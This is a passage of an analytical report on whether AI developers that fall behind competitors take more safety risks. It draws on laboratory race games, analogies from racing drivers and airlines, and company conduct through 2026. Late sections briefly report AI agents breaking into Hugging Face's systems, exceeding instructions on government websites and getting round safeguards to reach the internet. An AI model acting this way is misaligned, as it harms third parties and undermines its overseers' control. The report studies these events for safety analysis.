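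Finally, the differences between real managers are modest. The largest differences that Kempf and colleagues reported for falling markets and that Chen and colleagues found for the top 5% are each about a tenth of an average fund's risk. If a drop in rank changed an AI developer's safety risk by a similar proportion, the effect would be too small to notice next to the existing differences between companies. But fund managers work under strict limits on what they can own, while a developer has much more freedom in deciding how long to test a model.

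## What contestants do when a risk can end in an accident

People might be more careful with a safety shortcut that could hurt somebody than fund managers are with a gamble that could only earn investors a poor return. Fernández Domingos and Han included a kind of accident in their simulated AI race. Other researchers have studied racing drivers and airlines, whose accidents can kill, and weightlifters, who mostly risk only a failed lift.

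### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

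At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose every point from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which players knew from the start. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, would predict their behaviour in the race. Neither prediction came true. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

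Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition later, and participants in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% condition is hard to interpret, because 69% of participants in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference was not statistically significant in the regressions, which adjusted for nationality.

### Whether falling behind made people choose Unsafe

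After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that people copied their rivals. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe, that chance would have been about 65% if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002).

The evidence on rank is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for what the person chose in the first round, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The effect also changed direction after a person's own Unsafe move. The figures below follow from the coefficients, for someone who would have an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level with the rival:

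| What happened in the previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Only this person chose Unsafe | 46% | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

People who were behind were clearly more likely to choose Unsafe only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In simpler analyses that estimate the effect of rank without considering the previous round, people who were *ahead* were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this could be chance. The paper's title presents falling behind as the cause of unsafe development. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one coefficient with a p-value just under the usual significance threshold, in an analysis the researchers had not planned.

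Another problem with using a player's lead to explain behaviour in this game is that the lead depends only on how often each player has chosen Unsafe. An Unsafe choice is worth half a step more than a Safe one, so a player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times than the rival.

Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose team included Fernández Domingos and Han, got almost identical coefficients from the same data. Under these rules, the player with more Unsafe choices always wins, so the gap isn't evidence of their motives. People who like Unsafe tend to be ahead and tend to choose it again, which makes leaders look reckless and could hide an effect of falling behind.

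There could also be an error in the other direction. Anyone who is behind has a rival who has chosen Unsafe more often, and the regression controls only for the rival's last move. If people also retaliate for earlier moves, they will choose Unsafe more often when behind, even if they don't care about their rank.

Rank is not much help in predicting what an individual will do, either. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the model's total weight, and the player's lead for 14%. Even with all five facts, the model's predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss.

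### Losers who had nothing to fear

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so players who were behind had a reason to choose Unsafe even if they had no hope of catching up.

A player who is two steps behind after five rounds can draw level only by choosing Unsafe for four more rounds while the rival chooses Safe every time, and there is only a 41% chance that the race lasts that long. Even so, a player who is going to lose earns 1.4 extra points from each Unsafe choice at no risk. For a player who is going to win, each Unsafe choice in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60% adds almost seven percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points.

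With a maximum risk of 90%, a player can score more on average by losing on purpose. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, and the other chooses Safe once and then Unsafe eight times. The second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points with no risk of losing them. The first player wins with 118.4 points but has a 90% chance of losing them, which leaves 11.8 points on average.

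The rule resembles Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that only the most capable firm creates danger, and it has the same weakness. Losers had no accidents under this rule, so the experiment can't test whether contestants who are far behind become careful again. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also can't show how people behave when their mistakes would hurt others.

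Contestants' tendency to copy rivals doesn't depend on the setback rule in the same way, and a different experiment also suggests that people copy their rivals. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, set up tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of people followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. People took significantly less risk when they couldn't see what the winners had chosen, or when they had fewer rivals. If AI companies behave like this, a careless developer would make its competitors less careful whether they were ahead or behind, which supports the view that competition puts pressure on every developer.

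### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

Some models responded to danger much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to the predictions of a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. With its main settings, the simulation predicts 99% Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60%, and 2% at 90%. It matched people's choices only when it included a lot of random behaviour.

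Pham and colleagues then studied rank in races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. Some prompts described how much the company's executive liked risk, and others left this out. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe this often:

| Description of the executive | Leader | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Dislikes risk | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
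| Likes risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind. When the prompt called for more risk, it took more risk when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this reversal comes from the rules of the game, because choosing Unsafe more often puts players ahead. Rank made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano. With no description, it chose Unsafe 84% of the time as leader and 87% of the time in last place. But its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from about 3% to 99% depending on the description.

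Language models may not be able to keep track of who is ahead. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the players' new positions after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. So the language-model races are poor evidence about how company managers respond to rank. They show that a few words in a prompt can affect a model playing a company far more than its rank does.

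### Racing drivers under pressure from behind

A racing driver who takes too much risk can wreck the car and injure other drivers. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) used crashes as a sign of risk-taking in NASCAR, the main American stock car series. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals could overtake them in the season's standings, and this mattered more than their own opportunity to move up.

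The drivers who took the most risk were therefore those in danger of losing a place. The two-contestant model predicts the opposite, since a contestant who is ahead should play safe. But a driver has dozens of rivals, and Chen and colleagues' model predicts that a leader with several rivals close behind will gamble too. Another possible explanation is that people mind losing a place more than they enjoy gaining one.

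A cutoff in the standings also seems to matter. Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, studied the playoff at the end of the NASCAR season, in which the top ten drivers compete for the title while lower-ranked drivers stay in the same races. Playoff races had more accidents than other races. In the weeks before the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the points gap between them. This suggests that drivers cared about their rank and not just the points they had to make up. Similarly, finance professionals took more risk when they could see a ranking that didn't affect their pay.

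Crashes are an imperfect measure of how much risk a driver chose to take. Drivers with similar points probably have similarly fast cars, so they spend more time driving side by side, which makes collisions more likely.

Evidence from Formula One makes that explanation less convincing. On the radio programme Science Update, Bothner discussed research showing that Formula One drivers collide most often with rivals of similar age and rank. Similar age shouldn't put two cars next to each other on the track. The pattern also appeared only in good weather, although cars still race close together in the rain. In bad weather, drivers presumably concentrate on staying on the road. If so, rivalry leads to accidents mainly when people aren't already focused on the danger, which may often be the case at a company whose models have not yet caused serious harm.

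### Weightlifters just outside the medals

A weightlifter who fails a lift usually loses only the attempt, so weightlifting is weak evidence about accidents. It is better evidence about how a contestant's choices change with rank. Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition. Ranks changed enough to allow this comparison, since the average athlete's best and worst interim ranks in a competition were 6.4 places apart.

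Lifters took the most risk in sixth place, close to the medals. They attempted about 0.4 kg more in second place than in first, and about 0.24 kg more in fourth than in third. These were the largest differences between neighbouring places. Sponsorship and fame go mostly to medal winners, so a lifter in fourth has much more to gain from moving up one place than a lifter in 14th.

At a given weight, a weightlifter was at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the leaders performed worse under pressure, since they had every reason to try hard. A leader who chooses a cautious weight may therefore still fail more often than expected.

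### Airlines and their profits

Airlines are closer to AI developers, because a company decides how much to spend on safety and much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. An airline can save money by delaying maintenance, training its pilots less or keeping old planes longer.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. The comparison uses the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.2 instead of 3.4 per million departures.

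That estimate was fairly imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. So the effect probably doesn't come only from good managers both making more money and avoiding crashes.

The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, where each additional percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare for Rose to be confident about this difference, but it showed up strongly in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Rose suggested that the largest airlines might find it easier to pay for safety in a bad year, or that regulators might watch them more closely.

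In Audia and Greve's study, small shipbuilders became more cautious when profits fell. But caution saved them money, and it costs an airline money.

The airlines that took the most risk in Rose's study were short of money, as in gambling for resurrection, but they weren't necessarily behind their competitors. An airline can lose money for years while carrying more passengers than its rivals.

Peter Madsen found a different pattern in a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. The airlines had 915 accidents in that period, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, which Madsen based on its recent performance. For every 10% that profits were above or below the target, an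 accident was 7% less likely. The results were similar for 5,829 less serious incidents.

Madsen thinks that people take risks, often without realising it, to meet a goal that is within reach. In that case, the airlines in the most danger were those that had narrowly missed or only just met their target. Those that had fallen well short were safer, like the weightlifters ranked too low to win a medal.

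If Madsen is right, higher profits go with fewer accidents among airlines above their targets and with more accidents among airlines below theirs. Studies that test for a straight-line relationship will then get different results depending on which airlines they include, which Madsen offered as a reason why earlier research had been contradictory. This might explain Rose's result if most of the airlines in that study were above their targets, but Rose did not measure targets, so we can't tell.

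Airlines in financial trouble can also become more careful after an accident. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes research on what airlines around the world did after an accident that destroyed a plane. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with poor safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. They were replacing planes with models they considered more reliable, which is expensive because an airline usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium. The researchers' explanation is that a financially weak airline might not survive another scandal, while a prosperous one probably would.

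The researchers accept that safety tends to get worse when an airline's profits are low. But they point out that the senior managers who choose which planes to buy know what another accident would do to the company, while cost-cutting goes on elsewhere. Managers may even replace planes to make up for cuts they suspect are making the airline less safe. A company in trouble could therefore be more careful than its rivals in its most visible decisions but less careful in its everyday work, and an outsider who saw only the visible decisions would think it had become safer.

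## What AI developers have done when they fell behind

AI developers make some of their safety decisions in public and many more in private. Outsiders can see when a company publishes a system card, announces a pause or rewrites its safety framework, but they learn about rushed tests and weak monitoring mainly when an employee talks to a reporter or something goes wrong.

### Google after ChatGPT

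Google is the best example of a company that changed its attitude to risk after falling behind. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, but Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, out of general use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in December the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google also set up a "green lane" to speed up ethics reviews of its products.

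Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that the manager in charge of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled team members who thought Bard wasn't ready. Google said it was still investing in its AI ethics work.

Comparing Google before and after it fell behind doesn't show whether falling behind changed its behavior, because ChatGPT's popularity had also shown that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes. A company that had been holding back for fear of embarrassment might have relaxed after that, whatever its position in the race. Microsoft hurried as well, even though it had access to OpenAI's models. It put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023 and soon had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot had threatened some users. Microsoft could count as a leader because of its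 access to OpenAI's models, or as a trailing company because it was far behind Google in search.

The main danger in early 2023 was that chatbots would give wrong or offensive answers. Google's willingness to risk that doesn't show whether it would have accepted a higher chance of serious harm.

### Shorter tests and missing documents

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. GPT-4 stayed in first place for roughly a year. By April 2025, several rivals were close, and the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

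Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this, because the leader in that model takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. But OpenAI's 2025 framework relied on automated tests backed up by in-depth reviews, and automating a test can speed it up without weakening it.

Two other companies released models before publishing the documents that should have come with them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card. It published one in late August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company.

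These look like trailing developers cutting corners to catch up. Both companies were behind while they prepared their models and ahead once they released them. Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to first place on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, and Grok 4 did the same on Artificial Analysis's index. Comparing documents with ranks on release day would therefore make leaders look more careless. The laboratory race had the same problem, since players who often chose Unsafe tended to be ahead because of it.

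A late safety document does not prove that a company skipped the tests, and the company's position in the race may not be why it was late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, although OpenAI was not seen as a trailing developer at the time. xAI had already missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which suggests that it tended to publish late whatever its position in the race.

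### OpenAI's response to Gemini 3

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's models in several rankings. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, according to press reports. Altman postponed advertising and several other products so that more people could work on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and published an update to its system card the same day.

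When OpenAI fell behind after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it moved staff away from side projects, which costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. It released GPT-5.2 less than a month after Gemini 3 Pro, so it must have been working on the model before it fell behind. We don't know whether OpenAI would have tested the model for longer if it had still been in first place.

### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta fell behind in 2025, when developers found its Llama 4 models disappointing. Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of one of them to LMArena, where it ranked far higher than the version people could download. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it made openly available.

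Hiring expensive researchers raises variance but has no direct effect on safety risk. Keeping weights private reduces safety risk, although Meta also had a commercial reason to do it. Meta's clearest shortcut was in how it presented its results.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. In September a US government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre was promoting American AI, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large for bias to explain much of it.

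DeepSeek is evidence for the claim that trailing companies are less careful than leaders, but it had never led the race, so it can't show what a company does when it loses its lead. It also had much less computing power than its American rivals, and may have spent nearly all of it on capability for that reason.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic address competitors in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

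The reasoning is similar to Polborn's model, in which the danger depends only on the least careful player. If a criminal can get help from a competitor's model, OpenAI's strict safeguards protect fewer people. But if a rival's safeguards stopped only half of attempted misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped just 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it was met.

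Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. The clause does not depend on OpenAI's rank, so a careless release by a company far behind could trigger it even if OpenAI were in first place. People in the laboratory race also copied a rival's Unsafe choices, and that effect was clearer than the effect of being behind. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks, and in August it said it would revise the framework.

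Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this promise, which Semafor described as a binary trigger, with more flexible responses.

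Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible companies might take the lead. In a passage that PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost.

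Anthropic was one of the leading developers when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it was responding to the fear of falling behind. NASCAR drivers likewise crashed more often when more rivals were close enough to overtake them. Anthropic's change is good evidence that competition weakened a safety promise, and it supports the view that competition affects leaders too. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's conduct became more dangerous, because a company can drop a promise and still behave as before. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much.

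Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated July 8, 2026, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". When version 3.0 came out, *Time* reported that Anthropic had promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

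That second promise depends on Anthropic's position in the race. If Anthropic fell to third place and saw the same danger, it could go ahead without breaking its word. The policy's reasoning is that a delay by the leader might slow the race, but a delay by a company in third place would not. That may be right, but it also means that Anthropic planned to take risks when behind that it would not take when ahead. Anthropic might not actually take those risks, since a trailing company can still choose to wait.

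### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company had stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and was still holding back its largest planned run.

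OpenAI also had reason for caution because it had decided on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached it.

From August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability used tools. It had previously monitored its internal agents and its biggest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff couldn't rule it out within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

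The safeguards improved in OpenAI's own tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59%. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, with tighter limits on who could use its strongest cyber abilities.

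OpenAI was behind commercially when it paused frontier model training for two weeks. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in three months, and some shareholders wanted it to catch up. Its decision to pause under these conditions suggests that developers that fall behind don't always take on more risk.

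The accident is a better explanation for the pause than OpenAI's rank. Financially weak airlines also replaced more of their planes after a serious accident than prosperous ones did, perhaps because they couldn't survive another scandal. The pause is also weak evidence of how careful OpenAI had been beforehand. Its monitoring had gaps in July, when it was already trailing Anthropic in revenue. But Anthropic disclosed three security incidents from its own safety tests the same month, and in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The leader had therefore lost control of models too, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged OpenAI's incident more severe.

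Some commentators doubted that safety was the real reason for the pause. 刘 reported online suggestions that it was marketing, or that labs might start using safety as an excuse for disappointing training runs, which outsiders couldn't easily detect. Astra's later scores make the second suggestion less convincing for Astra, but it could still apply to the run that OpenAI held back.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack, a tiny fraction of its quarterly loss. The delay to later models could cost far more. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later releases.

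OpenAI paused again in September, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of every other model on Epoch AI's index. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had found several incidents from the summer of its agents exceeding their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the September delay followed an incident in which an internal model got round safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after a suspension of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

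Anthropic's delay in November was different because no accident had prompted it. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to alignment and other work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

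| 2026 | Developer's position | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, among the leaders | Dropped its promise to pause | Competition and a lack of regulation |
| August | OpenAI, behind Anthropic in revenue | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's cyber abilities |
| September | OpenAI, first on Epoch AI's index | Paused training of its latest models | Agents that exceeded their instructions or evaded safeguards |
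| November | Anthropic, first on the Intelligence Index | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No specific incident |

OpenAI paused when it was behind and when it was ahead, and Anthropic loosened its policy and slowed its training while at or near the top. These four cases don't support a simple link between rank and caution. Accidents seem to affect caution more than rank does, at least at OpenAI.

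Some employees thought both companies were still moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Curi and colleagues reported. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run about a week earlier.

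### Does a pause protect a lead?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supported the September call for a slowdown and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depended on other companies and governments.

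Critics noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was outcompeting OpenAI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, had challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate.

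The critics have a point that coordinated slowdowns would keep the leader in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The proposal would serve both safety and profit, whatever his motive.

A company that delays alone gives up some of its lead. Anthropic's lead was narrow, and six weeks is nearly half of the longest lead any company has held since GPT-4's. Amodei made the same argument in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Sacks's own test, the November delay counts in Anthropic's favour.

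The pause may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. A commenter on the forum suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 employees is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19. It therefore had less immediate need to impress investors than a company about to run out of money.

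One part of the delay, improving security, could directly protect Anthropic's lead by making it harder for rivals or governments to steal its models' weights and immediately gain the same capabilities. Better security also makes it harder for criminals to get a dangerous model, so Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to improve it.

Anthropic's decision also seems to conflict with its argument in February that slowing down alone would help less careful companies. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have slowed down because its competitors were losing time too. According to the commenter, Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because American companies had made it harder for them to train models on American models' outputs, and OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own pauses as Anthropic had. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down when doing so was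 less likely to put it behind, as its policy on leading the race would suggest.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company that behaves responsibly can get its rivals to do the same, because job candidates and customers prefer it and rivals want to win them back. Amodei called this a race to the top and admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. On this view, a company that lost its lead would lose some of its ability to make others more careful, though the account flatters the company Amodei heads.

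### What the other developers did

On September 12, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right. Google did not slow its releases, though, and brought out new Gemini 4 models in September, October and November. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models in November, so Google's frequent releases do not set it apart from the two companies it was trying to catch.

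Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, writing that every lab already had a reason to train its models safely because it faced "significant liability" for harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). By this argument, a trailing developer with a large existing business should be careful, and Meta does have a great deal to lose. The argument is weaker for harm that is hard to trace or too large to pay for.

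Meta's refusal fits the prediction that trailing developers will oppose rules that would freeze the order of the race. But Google and xAI were also behind, and their leaders supported slowing down. Leaders give up nothing by supporting a slowdown in a post, especially before anyone has agreed on the rules. Musk proposed giving competitors a week or two to review each other's new models before release. That could make releases safer, but it would also give a trailing company an early look at the leader's work.

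Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, also opposed new rules, saying that market forces were enough. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it has a commercial reason to want all of them to keep developing AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing but said that a handful of companies should not control it.

Berkowitz found no comparable change of mood in China in September. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had often published weights before, so this wasn't a new response to falling behind. Still, publishing weights is a cheap way for a trailing company to win users from a stronger proprietary model, and it adds to safety risk.

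Chinese competition also limits how far American companies are willing to slow down. Amodei argued that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Curi and colleagues reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause entirely because "the Chinese won't pause". So trailing developers may matter most because of what leaders expect them to do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing.

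### Safety grades and capability rank

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, grades companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, received grades in the D range.

The three companies with the best safety grades also had the most capable models. If grades were unrelated to capability, the same three of eight companies would top both lists only once in 56 times. But the order within the top three differed: Google had just taken first place in capability with Gemini 3 Pro, yet it had the lowest grade of the three.

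Even a strong correlation would not show that falling behind makes companies careless, since companies with more money can both hire more safety researchers and build better models. Companies also get credit in the index for what they publish, so one with a large policy team may score better than an equally careful company without one. Chinese companies are subject to different laws and publish much of their material in Chinese, which could affect their grades regardless of their rank.

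Caution might also improve a company's position in the race. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its responsible practices, and a company that attracts better researchers will probably build better models.

xAI shows why comparing companies at a single date can mislead. It received a D in the July 2025 edition, which came out a week or so after Grok 4 went to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. In December, when xAI had dropped behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it received a D again. Its rank changed a great deal in five months and its grade didn't, which suggests that the grade reflected something more lasting about the company.

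## Pay, rankings and disclosure that could weaken the effect

A developer that falls behind may become less careful because it has a lot to gain from catching up and little to lose in an accident. Boards can change these incentives by setting executives' pay, testing companies by choosing how to publish rankings, and legislators by deciding what developers must disclose and who pays for harm. Most of the evidence on pay and rankings comes from finance, where the worst outcome is usually a bad return.

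### Smaller prizes, or prizes for moderation

The simplest change to pay is to narrow the gap between first and second prize, so that an executive whose company is behind has less to gain from a gamble. But Lazear and Rosen's theory implies that a smaller gap also gives people less reason to work hard.

Hvide found that tournaments encourage too much risk and too little work, and suggested giving the prize to whoever comes closest to a moderate target instead. Suppose the target is the leader's average result, a trailing contestant's average is one point lower, and both contestants' results have a standard deviation of one point. In an ordinary contest, the trailing contestant wins 24% of the time, or 33% if it doubles its standard deviation. When the prize goes to the result nearest the target, it wins 36% of the time if it keeps its standard deviation at one point and 27% if it doubles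 it, because overshooting the target hurts its chances as much as falling short by the same amount.

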